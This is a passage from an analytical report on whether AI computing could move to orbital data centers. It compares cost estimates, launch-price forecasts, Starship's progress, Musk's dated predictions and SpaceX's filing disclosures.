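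Space-native work can include training. *SatDL* (2026) describes a system in which satellites train a shared model on images or sensor readings they have collected. The satellites exchange model updates, and they also send each other some of the raw data when that shortens the total time.

*When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) gives a method for comparing locations for a particular computing job. The method rules out any location that misses a fixed requirement, such as a maximum delay, and scores the others from 0 to 1 on a weighted average of cost, reliability, energy use and other factors. For software that detects intruders in a spacecraft's systems, an orbital data center scored 0.745 and the spacecraft's own computer scored 0.742. The two are effectively tied, since their order was reversed before a penalty for missing data was applied.

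For a training job modeled on Project Suncatcher, the ground scored 0.784, orbit 0.675 and a split between them 0.352. The ground ranked first even though Thummala and Falco assumed that training would cost $12 per unit there and $10 in orbit. All the inputs were hypothetical, and different weights could change the ranking. The example mainly illustrates that a lower price might not be enough to move a job to orbit.

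The calculations on networks, data and delay suggest roughly this order, from the easiest work to move to the hardest:

| Kind of computing | What decides it | How readily it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing satellite images | The data is already in orbit | Very readily |
| Inference without a deadline, such as summarizing archives | Little data, and delay doesn't matter | Readily |
| Chat with language models | Little data and a tolerable delay | Readily |
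| AI agents that use tools on the ground | Number of exchanges in a row | Partly |
| Training large models | Links between satellites | Only with faster links or fewer exchanges |
| Databases, websites and video | Constant lookups or large files | Poorly |
| Phones and laptops | Instant response, even without a connection | Only some AI features |
| Vehicles and factory control | Response within milliseconds, without interruption | Hardly at all |

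Databases are difficult to move to orbit because programs often look up one item, wait for it, and then use it to find the next. Fifty lookups that take half a millisecond each inside a data center add up to 25 milliseconds. If the program stayed on the ground and the database moved to orbit, the same lookups could take 4 seconds. Moving both would solve this, but shops, banks and sensors on Earth would still have to send every change to orbit.

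A phone could send its hardest AI requests to orbit, as it already sends them to data centers, but it would still need a processor to run its screen, camera and radio. A car traveling at 108 km/h moves 2.4 m during an 80-millisecond delay, and it also has to brake safely in a tunnel, where it could lose its satellite link. Some factory controllers correct a machine's movement every millisecond, but light takes more than 4 milliseconds to travel to a satellite at 650 km and back, a delay that better lasers cannot reduce.

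Computing in orbit would also create work for servers on the ground. When an agent in orbit searches a company's records, the company's servers have to process the search. If 99.999% of computing were in space, Earth would have only one 500-watt server for every 500 satellites of 100 kW.

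## Estimates of cost

Much AI work could run in orbit, but companies will move it there only if orbit is cheaper than the ground or offers something worth paying extra for. A satellite's sunlight is free, but its owner has to pay for the launch and build a spacecraft around chips that nobody can repair. The launch price matters a great deal in published estimates, which differ on how low it has to fall, mainly because they include different things.

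### Google's forecast of launch prices

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram with the total mass it had launched. The price fell from at least $30,000 for Falcon 1, the company's first rocket, to about $1,800 for Falcon Heavy, when the total stood at about 400 tons. That is a fall of roughly 20% for every doubling of the mass launched. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, and solar panels have followed a similar one for over 40 years. If it continues,

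price = $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ,

where n is the number of times the total has doubled since 400 tons. Another 370,000 tons would be almost ten doublings and would bring the price just below $200/kg. It would take about 1,800 flights of a Starship that carries 200 tons, or 180 a year until about 2035. With only 104,000 more tons, the price would fall to about $300.

This result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The team got learning rates from 18% to 24%, depending on which data it used, which would give final prices from about $255 down to about $120. The starting point matters even more. If the curve started from $1,800 at 4,000 tons instead of 400, reaching $200 would take 3.7 million tons.

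SpaceX is well past 400 tons. Van Berkel gives 12 to 16 Falcon launches a month in 2025, with 20 to 29 Starlink satellites on a typical flight, which comes to roughly 2,000 tons in that year alone. The curve would then predict a price of about $1,000/kg or less. Forethought put the price at about $1,500/kg in early 2026, so it has fallen more slowly than predicted. Google's researchers defend their starting point by noting that prices dropped sharply when SpaceX introduced new rockets. That is reasonable, but it means the forecast depends more on one new rocket than on gradual learning.

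Customers would also have to buy most of the launches before the price fell to $200/kg. If prices followed Google's curve, launching the 370,000 tons would cost about $108 billion, an average of $290/kg. AI companies could afford that over ten years, but the early buyers would pay far more than $200/kg.

The team's second method starts from Starship's planned design. It estimates that launches would cost SpaceX about $460/kg if every part flies once, $60/kg if every part flies ten times and $15/kg if every part flies 100 times. Reuse cannot lower the cost below about $8/kg, which is the cost of the fuel. At a profit margin of 75%, the highest estimate the team found for SpaceX, customers would pay $240/kg for launches that cost SpaceX $60/kg. SpaceX could therefore launch its own data centers for as little as a quarter of what Google would pay.

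### What $200 per kilogram would buy

To show why a launch price of $200/kg matters, Google's researchers used the example of a Starlink v2 mini satellite, which weighs 575 kg, has panels that produce about 28 kW and lasts five years. Launching it at that price would cost $115,000, or about $810 per kilowatt per year. US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity, including cooling and other overhead. At $3,600/kg, the price the researchers use for Falcon 9, launching the satellite would cost $14,700 per kilowatt per year.

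The comparison covers only the cost of the launch, not of building the satellite, replacing failed chips or running the system, and the team says it is not a full economic analysis. *The $200/kg Threshold*, a commentary on the paper, notes that people sometimes repeat the number as though it proved a data center in space would beat one on Earth.

Two corrections raise the estimated cost of the launch. With Turyshev's losses, the satellite weighs about 35 kg for each kilowatt of computing, which raises the cost from $810 to $1,400 a year. The operator also pays for the launch at the start, while a ground operator pays for electricity as it is used. At 10% interest, this raises the $1,400 to about $1,850. Both figures are still within the range for ground power. The comparison also leaves out a saving, because the satellite replaces the building and the cooling plant.

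### Turyshev's test

Turyshev includes these missing parts. His condition for an orbital data center to compete is roughly

(launch cost + construction cost per kg) × kg per kW + ground links + operations ≤ cost of ground facilities per kW.

The comparison excludes chips, because both kinds of data center need them. He assumes that ground facilities cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, including buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. To match that at 40 kg per kilowatt, a space data center can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. Falcon 9's list price is about $3,400/kg for the launch alone. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers the limit by $25/kg.

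Epoch AI narrows the wide range for the ground benchmark by estimating that a typical large AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The non-computing cost, equal to $14,000 per kilowatt, would allow $350/kg in Turyshev's test.

His condition compares purchase prices, which favors orbit in one way and the ground in another. A building outlasts several generations of satellites, but it also needs electricity. Spreading each cost over its own lifetime deals with both. In its model of yearly costs, Epoch AI multiplies the price of a facility by 0.13 and the price of servers by 0.24 to get annual costs with interest. The $14,000 becomes about $1,820 a year, and electricity adds about $590. If the servers' factor also applies to satellites, one that cost about $10,000 per kilowatt, without its chips,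 would match the ground. The limit per kilogram then depends on the satellite's mass:

| Satellite | Mass per kW | Limit for launch and construction | Left for construction if launch costs $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 10 kg | $1,000/kg | $800/kg |
| SpaceX's AI1 design | 14 kg | $720/kg | $520/kg |
| Starlink v2 mini, with Turyshev's losses | 35 kg | $290/kg | $90/kg |
| Turyshev's cluster | 49 kg | $205/kg | $5/kg |

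For comparison, a $40,000 car that weighs 1.6 tons costs $25/kg. A factory that makes hundreds of thousands of satellites might well build them for $500/kg, but no one could build them for $5/kg, because the raw materials would cost more than that. So at $200/kg, only light satellites could compete.

### Idle time and short lives

All these limits assume that a satellite works as long and as hard as a ground data center. If it doesn't, the same spending buys less computing. Turyshev multiplies the cost by a penalty for satellites that fail early:

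penalty = λT / (1 − e^(−λT)),

where λ is the rate at which satellites fail per year and T is the planned life. With a 10% failure rate and a five-year life, the penalty is 1.27. With 20% it is 1.58.

Idle time also raises the cost. A satellite may wait for a ground station, restart after a radiation error or lack customers. If it does 80% as much useful work as a ground data center of the same size, each unit of work costs 25% more. Together with a 10% failure rate, this raises the cost by 59%, and Turyshev's limit of $250 to $1,000/kg falls to between $157 and $630/kg.

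He also calculates a penalty for obsolescence, since nobody can upgrade a satellite's chips. If the performance per watt of new chips improves by about 20% a year, the combined penalty for failures and obsolescence is 1.93. Applying this in full seems too harsh, because ground operators also use chips for several years as newer ones come out, though they can choose when to replace them.

### What cheaper power can save

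Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so free sunlight would not give computing in space a decisive advantage. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of owning and running a typical one-gigawatt data center in the United States at $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that, according to the title of the May 2026 analysis, which van Berkel cites. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overhead. These assumptions imply a power cost of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total.

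Free power would thus save 7%. An orbital data center would lose that saving if it did 7% less useful work for the same money. If electricity cost three times as much, its share would rise to about 18%, still far below the servers' share.

Orbit could also save the cost of ground facilities, which is about a fifth of the total by Epoch AI's figures. Power and facilities together make up 28%, so even if launches and spacecraft cost nothing, orbit could cut the total by at most about that much unless it also saved on taxes and staff. Van Berkel's table is more favorable to orbit because it puts computing hardware at only 35% to 40% of construction costs, compared with 68% ($30 billion of $44 billion) in Epoch AI's figures. Since van Berkel names Epoch AI as his source, Epoch AI's figure is probably the better one.

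The lifetime of the chips affects cost more than the price of power does. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years. The increase is more than seven times the electricity bill. Chip failures and idle time are therefore the first concern for a company that wants cheap computing from orbit.

### Independent estimates

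The most detailed published breakdown appears in ESPI's *Data Centres in Space* (2025), from the European Space Policy Institute, a think tank in Vienna. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed its cost model for one gigawatt in a sun-synchronous orbit. They assumed that a Starship launch costs $10 million and carries 87.5 tons, which is $114/kg, and that ordinary chips last two years in orbit. In millions of dollars, for P megawatts over t years, the model gives:

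- ground data center: 28.8P + 9.0Pt
- 96 large stations of about 10 MW: 30.6P + 11.4Pt
- 6,700 satellites of 150 kW: 55.1P + 28.3Pt

Over five years, a gigawatt of computing would cost $74 billion on the ground, $88 billion in large stations and $197 billion in small satellites. The stations cost much less than the satellites because robots replace only their worn-out chips. The small satellites get no repairs, so the operator throws away working panels and radiators every two years. Based on the model's cost breakdown, if the satellites and their chips lasted five years instead, they would still cost about 55% more than computing on the ground.

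The TUM team concludes that large stations would become cheaper than data centers on the ground if chips lasted more than three years. That result depends on a design that neither Google nor SpaceX has chosen, and ESPI itself says that no commercially available robots can assemble such stations. The model's ground data center is also expensive, at $74 billion compared with about $43 billion over five years in Epoch AI's model, partly because TUM includes the cost of replacement hardware from the first year. A lower ground estimate would make orbit less competitive.

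Forethought's estimate from May 2026 is closer to what SpaceX plans. It holds the cost of chips constant at $25.6 billion per gigawatt and varies the rest. In this estimate, a data center on the grid costs $37.6 billion over five years. An orbital one costs $48.2 billion with launches at $250/kg, $35.0 billion at $100/kg and $30.3 billion at $50/kg. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter hardware. Orbit is 7% cheaper than the grid at $100/kg and 19% cheaper at $50/kg.

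These figures include an allowance for chips that fail. Forethought assumes that 9% of the remaining computing capacity fails each year, which leaves 62% after five years. It adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. This may be too much, because capacity would average about 80% over the five years, and 25% more hardware would make up for the lost computing. But the 9% comes from a Meta cluster on the ground, and failures in orbit could be more frequent.

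Consulting firms are mostly more pessimistic. BCG estimates that orbital data centers now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground ones. It considers them unlikely to compete on cost, though they could become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years. In *Data centers in space*, Thunder Said Energy expects costs to be twice as high as on Earth. According to TelecomLive's *AI’s power hunger sparks race for space data centres*, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that one gigawatt in orbit would cost $170 billion, more than three times the cost on the ground.

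| Estimate | Main assumptions | Cost compared with the ground | Launch price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch of a Starlink v2 mini against ground electricity | Similar at $200/kg | About $200/kg, for power only |
| Turyshev | 40 kg per kW, chips left out | Launch alone is at least 3.4 times the limit at Falcon 9 prices | $250 to $1,000/kg, including construction |
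| ESPI and TUM, large stations | $114/kg, chips last two years, robots replace them | 19% more over five years | Under $150/kg, with longer-lived chips |
| ESPI and TUM, small satellites | $114/kg, everything replaced every two years | 2.7 times as much | None given |
| Forethought | Satellites last five years and lose 9% of their computing a year | 28% more at $250/kg, 7% less at $100/kg | About $100/kg |
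| BCG | Present technology | 2.5 to 3 times as much | None given |
| Thunder Said Energy | AI data center in space | Twice as much | None given |
| Wood Mackenzie | One gigawatt for $170 billion | More than 3 times as much | None given |

The break-even launch prices are less precise than they look. ESPI's report gives two for the same TUM model, under $150/kg where it describes the model and about $400/kg in an earlier chapter. Still, no estimate that covers a whole orbital data center shows it to be competitive at today's launch prices, and those that show it becoming competitive depend on Starship or a similar rocket.

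### Starship's record by late 2026

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, after thirteen suborbital test flights (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth*, 2026). The previous flight, on 24 July, went mostly well, but the booster splashed down hard (Spaceflight Now, *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight*, 2026). Two weeks before the orbital flight, Wall (2026), in *SpaceX's next Starship launch will lift off on Sept. 22*, reported that SpaceX planned to deploy 26 Starlink satellites and fly for about ten hours. Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* confirms that the ship released satellites, but it came down north of Hawaii after three hours.

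The flight was a major step because it showed that the rocket could deliver a useful load to orbit. But the load was much smaller than the one used in the cost estimates. If each satellite weighed 2,000 kg, van Berkel's figure for the newest Starlink model, the 26 satellites weighed 52 tons, about a quarter of the planned 200 tons. If the flight cost $95 million, Forethought's estimate for a Starship used only once, SpaceX paid about $1,800/kg, the same as Falcon Heavy's price in Google's curve.

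Further progress depends mainly on reuse. Forethought and Google's researchers made separate estimates of what each kilogram would cost SpaceX:

| Flights per vehicle | Forethought | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $475 | $460 |
| 10 | $93 | $60 |
| 100 | $19 | $15 |

Forethought calculates that reusing only the booster would bring the cost to about $228. To get near $100, SpaceX would also have to fly each upper stage about ten times. By early 2026 it had caught boosters with the launch tower's arms and reflown one, but it had never caught or reused an upper stage. The upper stage that returned in September landed in the sea, so it was not caught either. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem". Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record is 33, so ten flights is not an extravagant target, but Falcon boosters do not have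 to survive reentry from orbit.

The launch rate has even further to go, since Starship has flown fourteen times since April 2023, or about four times a year, and Google's curve requires an average of 180 flights a year. TUM also assumes that Starship can carry only 70% as much to a sun-synchronous orbit as to an ordinary low orbit. If so, a launch that costs $100/kg to low orbit would cost $143/kg for a data center in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which is enough to erase the small saving in Forethought's middle case.

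Competition may eventually lower launch costs. STOA (2026), the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, reports that the European Space Agency is aiming for a launch cost of €280/kg with a new heavy rocket. Forethought estimates that Starship's closest rivals are three to five years behind.

### Whether speed could justify a higher price

Some supporters accept that orbital data centers might cost more but argue that they would be ready sooner. Bain & Company, another consulting firm, writes that they would bypass the power and permitting limits that slow construction on Earth, and expects them to begin scaling in the early 2030s. In many parts of the United States, a new data center can wait up to five years for a grid connection, which is expensive when AI companies are short of computing.

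Orbital computing could justify a higher cost if it were available sooner. In Forethought's most expensive orbital case, a gigawatt in orbit costs $10.6 billion more over five years than one on the grid. If the orbital capacity were ready a year earlier, it would have to earn $10.6 billion in profit that year to make up the difference, more than the $8.5 billion it costs to own and run a gigawatt on the ground for a year. With a two-year head start, it would need $5.3 billion a year, which is conceivable during a severe shortage. If orbit cost twice as much as the ground, as Thunder Said Energy estimates, the extra cost would be about $43 billion, which hardly any delay on the ground would justify.

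The comparison with the grid also overstates the case for orbit, because a company in a hurry can generate its own power on the ground. Forethought estimates $36.8 billion per gigawatt for a site with solar panels and gas, slightly less than for one on the grid, and $42.5 billion for one with only solar panels and batteries. Avoiding the grid thus adds at most $4.9 billion per gigawatt. A company would have little reason to pay much more than that to avoid the grid by going to orbit, unless gas turbines are sold out and local opposition blocks the solar sites.

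Ground construction is already quick where these obstacles are absent. xAI, Musk's AI company, got its first Memphis data center running in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt, putting a gigawatt in orbit would take 50 fully loaded Starship flights, or about 12 years at Starship's average launch rate since 2023. At Turyshev's 40 kg per kilowatt, it would take 200 flights.

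Orbit could become the faster place to add computing capacity once SpaceX has the factories and launches Starship every day. SpaceX could then keep adding satellites of the same design, while a developer on the ground has to find land, power and permission for each new site. Forethought's fast scenario has up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030, after more than 10,000 launches in a single year. Its slow scenario has about 4 GW by the end of 2031. Starship has flown fourteen times in three and a half years, so the slow scenario looks much more realistic.

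Speed is no reason to abandon existing data centers. Their owners have already paid for the buildings and grid connections, so when the servers wear out, they need to pay only for new servers and running costs. Van Berkel estimates running costs at about $900 per kilowatt a year, including power. To beat that, a satellite could cost at most $3,750 per kilowatt, excluding chips, compared with $10,000 if it were competing with a new data center. If the satellite weighs 10 kg per kilowatt, the limit for launch and construction combined falls from $1,000/kg to $375/kg.

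## Forecasts and company filings

Orbital computing can compete on price only if Starship becomes much cheaper to fly, and nobody knows when that will happen. Musk made several forecasts about it in 2026. They are weaker evidence than tests or calculations, especially since he sells the product, but most of them can be checked because they include dates, which Page's reported prediction does not.

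### Musk's dates

| Date in 2026 | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| January, Davos | AI in space is a "no-brainer" and achievable within two to three years | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| 2 February, SpaceX's website | Space will be the cheapest place for AI compute within two to three years | February 2028 to February 2029 |
| 5 February, interview | The same, within 36 months and probably closer to 30 | August 2028 to February 2029 |
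| 5 February, interview | SpaceX will launch more AI capacity each year than the total on Earth | Early 2031 |
| 31 October, post on X | Orbit will add more capacity each month than the ground | 2028 |
| 31 October, post on X | Orbit will be far ahead of the ground | 2029 |
| 6 November, investment conference | The first Starmind satellites will launch | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 6 November, investment conference | Launches will reach significant volume, then "very, very large volume" | 2028, then 2029 |

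Musk made the 2 February forecast when he announced that SpaceX was taking over xAI, according to Fortune (2026). Van Berkel's paper dates the same words to October 2025, which would make the deadline four months earlier.

Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Musk. In the transcript, Patel's *Elon Musk*, Musk predicts that within five years SpaceX will launch more AI capacity every year than the cumulative total on Earth, at least a few hundred gigawatts a year. The headline of Ma (2026), *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, understates this prediction.

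Even that would not necessarily lead to a 99.999% share. If each year's launches carried as much computing capacity as there was on the ground, and satellites lasted five years, the fleet would level off at five times the ground's capacity, or 83% of the total. To reach 99.999%, each year's launches would have to carry about 20,000 times the ground's capacity.

As IT之家 reported it, Musk's 31 October post forecasts the capacity added each month in 2028, but its 2029 forecast could refer to either additions or total capacity. The IEA's projection implies that data centers on the ground will add about 0.9 GW a month. Matching that in orbit would take about 7,400 satellites a month, at 120 kW each. An investing article on Webull gives 30 to 50 satellites per Starship, so SpaceX would need 150 to 250 flights a month in 2028. If Musk meant total capacity for 2029, capacity in orbit would have to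 exceed about 95 GW that year, which would take roughly 800,000 satellites.

According to the same article, SpaceX's mid-2026 roadmap had two prototypes launching in early 2027 and production rising toward 1 GW a year by late 2027. To meet the October forecast, SpaceX would have to launch nearly 1 GW every month a year after that.

The first launch may already be late. At the Baron Investment Conference in November, Musk estimated that it would happen in the third quarter of 2027, adding "I'm just guessing here", as Rogers (2026) reported in *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*. If he meant the satellites in the earlier roadmap, the date had slipped by about half a year within a few months. But he may have meant a later version that SpaceX designed with Nvidia, in which case the prototypes could still fly before it.

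### Why Musk expects the ground to run short

Patel opened the interview with the objection that energy makes up only 10% to 15% of a data center's cost. Musk replied that the problem is getting the power at all. He argued that chip production is growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China is nearly flat. Companies can build their own gas plants, as xAI did, but he said turbines are sold out through 2030 because only three companies cast the blades and vanes inside them.

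He also argued that people underestimate how much generating capacity a data center needs. Cooling the chips in the hottest hour of the year adds 40% in Memphis, he said, and covering for generators that are offline for maintenance adds another 20% to 25%. He estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or 3 kW each. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit has no hot season, though it needs spare panels and radiators.

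This is a better argument for orbit than free sunlight, but it doesn't show that orbit will be cheapest. Patel calculated that enough solar panels to supply a terawatt would cover about 1% of US land. Musk answered that permits and import tariffs stand in the way, but a government could remove these political obstacles faster than SpaceX could build a fleet of satellites. Musk also said that SpaceX and Tesla are each building toward 100 GW of solar cell production a year, which would ease the shortage on the ground too.

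### From a million tons a year to the Moon

SpaceX's first large goal is to add 100 GW a year by launching about a million tons of satellites. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before it sold shares to the public, SpaceX wrote that the current Starship is designed to carry 100 tons when fully reusable, and that later versions should carry twice as much. At 100 tons per flight, a million tons takes 10,000 flights a year, more than one an hour. Musk accepted that number in the interview and said that 20 to 30 ships might be enough if each could fly about every 30 hours. Thirty ships at that pace would make about 8,800 flights a year, which is roughly the number needed, but no Starship upper stage has yet flown twice.

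According to the filing, SpaceX launched 1,210 tons in 2023, 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025, growth of about 35% a year. At that rate it would reach a million tons a year in the mid-2040s, and even if the mass doubled every year, it would take until about 2034. Musk's forecast for early 2031 would require still faster growth. At his figure of 100 kW per ton, 300 GW a year means 3 million tons a year, so the mass would have to more than triple every year.

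Musk's plan also requires buyers for that much computing. Van Berkel points out that projected worldwide investment in AI data centers for 2030 is well below 100 GW a year. Such projections have often been too low, but actual investment would have to exceed them by a wide margin to support Musk's plan.

Musk thinks launches from Earth can reach about 1 TW a year before the supply of rocket fuel becomes a problem. After that, he wants to switch to factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher there, called a mass driver. "We're actually going to have a mass driver on the Moon," he said, according to The Space Review. Launching this way is physically easier on the Moon than on Earth because the Moon has no air and much weaker gravity.

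Musk told Patel that a mass driver could probably launch a petawatt (1,000 TW) a year. At 100 kW per ton, that is 10 billion tons of satellites, about five times the world's annual steel production. Accelerating them to the Moon's escape velocity would take only about 1 TW of continuous power, so the hard part would be manufacturing. Moving 99.999% of computing to space depends on something like this, which is the part of the plan with the least evidence. In the filing, SpaceX listed manufacturing on the Moon among the industries that "do not exist today".

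### How earlier dates turned out

The dates for Musk's 2026 forecasts about cost and capacity have not yet arrived, so his record with rockets is the best available guide. In April 2011, he expected the Falcon Heavy to fly in about 2013, but it first flew in February 2018. In September 2017, he presented a plan to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024, but Starship had not reached orbit by then. In September 2019, he said Starship might reach orbit in less than six months. It took seven years, although test flights had come close to orbital speed since 2024.

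These misses are famous, and people remember missed dates better than the ones SpaceX met. The rockets did eventually fly, and one Falcon 9 booster had flown again 34 times by March 2026, though many in the industry had once doubted that reuse would pay. Musk's record therefore suggests taking his goals more seriously than his dates. If his cost forecast ran about five years late, as the Falcon Heavy did, space would become the cheapest place for AI in 2033 or 2034.

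SpaceX made a more accurate forecast in its filing. In June it expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and the rocket did so in September. But SpaceX made that forecast only a few months ahead, and the first load was 26 satellites, while the company expects a Starship to carry up to 60.

### What SpaceX told investors

US securities law requires a company that sells shares to disclose the risks in a filing, and investors can sue if the filing misleads them. In April, The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that a draft of SpaceX's IPO filing called orbital AI computing an early-stage effort that relies on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted this with Musk's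 remark at Davos three months earlier.

The contrast between the filing's risk section and Musk's interviews is real but easy to exaggerate, because lawyers list almost every conceivable risk to protect the company if things go wrong. Neither source is a neutral forecast. The passages promoting SpaceX's plans are more revealing, because the company had an incentive to sound confident there. SpaceX wrote that it had already solved the hardest part of developing AI satellites and that it was the only company able to build them at scale. Yet on price it claimed only that orbital data centers "can eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time", whereas Musk had said four months earlier that this would take two to three years.

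SpaceX expected to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028", later than the date Musk gave in November. The two dates are compatible if the 2027 launches are tests. The company gave no date for the goal of 100 GW a year and warned that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

The company also wrote that AI satellites "at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without it, SpaceX could still launch some, but more slowly and at higher cost. This agrees with the independent cost estimates, and outsiders can follow SpaceX's progress toward full reusability. Rogers reported that in early November, SpaceX was aiming to make its first attempt to catch a returning upper stage on the 13th.

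At the same conference, Musk said Starship would lower the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 100 or more. SpaceX's filing gives a similar figure, a reduction of at least 99%, but measures it from the historical average of $18,500/kg, so the minimum reduction would bring the cost to $185/kg. By Forethought's estimate, computing in orbit would probably still cost more at that price than computing on grid power, so SpaceX would have to get launch costs well below $185/kg to make orbit cheaper.

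Musk told Patel that chips are quite reliable once they have passed their early failures, which SpaceX can find by running them on the ground first. SpaceX was much more cautious in its filing, telling investors that it could not easily repair or upgrade hardware in orbit and that failed parts could permanently reduce capacity. The company also doesn't usually insure its satellites or launches. A Starship carrying 100 tons of AI1 satellites would hold about 7 MW of computing, with chips worth roughly $180 million at the price Forethought assumes, and SpaceX would bear the whole loss if the rocket failed.

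SpaceX overstated one warning when it wrote that nobody had ever operated or attempted to operate AI computing in orbit. Starcloud had been running an Nvidia chip there since late 2025, on a satellite that SpaceX launched, and Musk cited that satellite in November as a sign that the technology works. SpaceX may have meant computing on a commercial scale.

### Terafab and the money on the ground

A company's spending is usually better evidence of what it expects than anything it publishes. SpaceX's largest investment related to orbital computing is Terafab, a project with Tesla to make AI chips. Intel joined in April 2026. According to the June filing, the partners had agreed only on a general framework and had not set a schedule or budget.

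By August, SpaceX and Tesla had committed $16.8 billion to a plant in Texas, and the total could reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*. The plant, in Grimes County, would have more than 100 million square feet of space. Construction of a second site began in April at Tesla's factory in Austin, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026).

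This is a serious commitment, but mostly to making chips. SpaceX plans to design some of them for space, but both companies could use the plant's output on the ground if orbital data centers failed. The sum is also modest for SpaceX, whose ground-based AI division spent $7.7 billion on equipment and construction in the first three months of 2026.

Terafab's long-term goal is to produce 1 TW of computing hardware a year, which is also the most that Musk thinks SpaceX can launch from Earth annually. If there were 20 GW of computing on the ground, launching all of Terafab's output would keep about 99.6% of computing in space, less than the 99.999% in Page's reported prediction.

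Meanwhile, SpaceX is quickly expanding its computing on Earth. Terzo reports that it had 1.4 GW in mid-2026 and that Musk set a tentative target of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, though he thought 15 GW more likely after delays. SpaceX alone might then have about as much computing on the ground as the 20 GW assumed in these calculations for the whole world. The AI company Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing on the ground until May 2029, months after Musk expects computing in space to become cheaper. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

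Other companies are also investing in ground data centers, on a larger scale. Goldman (2026) reported a projection that worldwide spending on them will exceed $5 trillion by the end of the decade. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 110 GW. These companies may think Musk is wrong, or they may need the computing before orbital data centers can supply it.

### Google's and Blue Origin's timetables

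Google's executives expect a slower change. In a Fox News interview in November 2025, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he had no doubt that in a decade or so people would see space as a more normal place to build data centers. In that month's announcement, Travis Beals repeated Google's forecast that launch prices would fall below $200/kg by the mid-2030s. Both dates are roughly seven years later than Musk's. Neither statement implies that almost all computing would move to space.

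Google has less at stake in an early date than SpaceX does, so its timetable is somewhat more credible. Google also launched its first test satellite ahead of schedule.

Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin competes with SpaceX, predicted in October 2025 that gigawatt data centers would operate in space within 10 to 20 years and eventually be cheaper than those on the ground because sunlight there is constant. Blue Origin has since applied to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites, IT之家 reports. If each satellite supplied 100 kW, the constellation would have about 5 GW. That would be a fifth of all computing capacity if there were another 20 GW on the ground.

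### Some, most or nearly all

Several skeptics accept that some computing will move. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called orbital data centers ridiculous under present conditions. He cited launch costs and the difficulty of fixing a broken chip in space, and said they would not matter at scale this decade. Altman is a rival of Musk's and has invested heavily in ground data centers, but his reasons match the independent cost estimates. Van Berkel, who has no such rivalry, takes a similar position and expects inference to run in orbit and the largest training runs to stay on Earth. Sutherland, in *From Starlink to SkyMind*, expects orbit to take the work that benefits from being there, such as processing satellite data, and considers the idea feasible but not easy.

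Independent space experts have commented mostly on Starship, which the other plans depend on. Scientific American calculates that one of SpaceX's targets would require a flight every four and a half hours by 2028. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellites, told the magazine that he expects Starship to work, but not as soon as some of SpaceX's fans think. Sowers, a rocket engineer, worries about its recurring engine problems. Henry, another expert, is more favorable, arguing that Musk achieves a great deal even when he misses his goal by half or more. All three views are consistent with a large orbital industry that develops later than planned.

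Forethought goes further and considers it credible that most of the new computing capacity built in the 2030s could be in orbit. According to a SpaceWar article, Wedbush financial analyst Dan Ives expects space to become the natural home for computing over eight to ten years. The article objects that justifying SpaceX's share price requires several uncertain developments together, including steady growth at Starlink, a working Starship and a Terafab chip that makes up five or six generations of manufacturing. If five independent conditions each had a 70% chance, all five would be met only 17% of the time. That calculation is too harsh a test of orbital computing, which could succeed with chips from other manufacturers and without fast growth at Starlink. The conditions are also linked, because a cheap Starship would help with several of them.

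Of these forecasters, only Musk has endorsed 99.999%. Philip Johnston, whose company Starcloud also sells orbital computing, comes closest. In October 2025, he predicted that within ten years companies would build nearly all new data centers in space. His forecast covers only new data centers, so it is much weaker than a prediction of 99.999% of all computing. If the ground had 100 GW when the change began, and companies then built 99 of every 100 new gigawatts in orbit, orbit's share could approach 99% after enormous growth but never exceed it.

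## Permission to launch and effects on the sky and atmosphere

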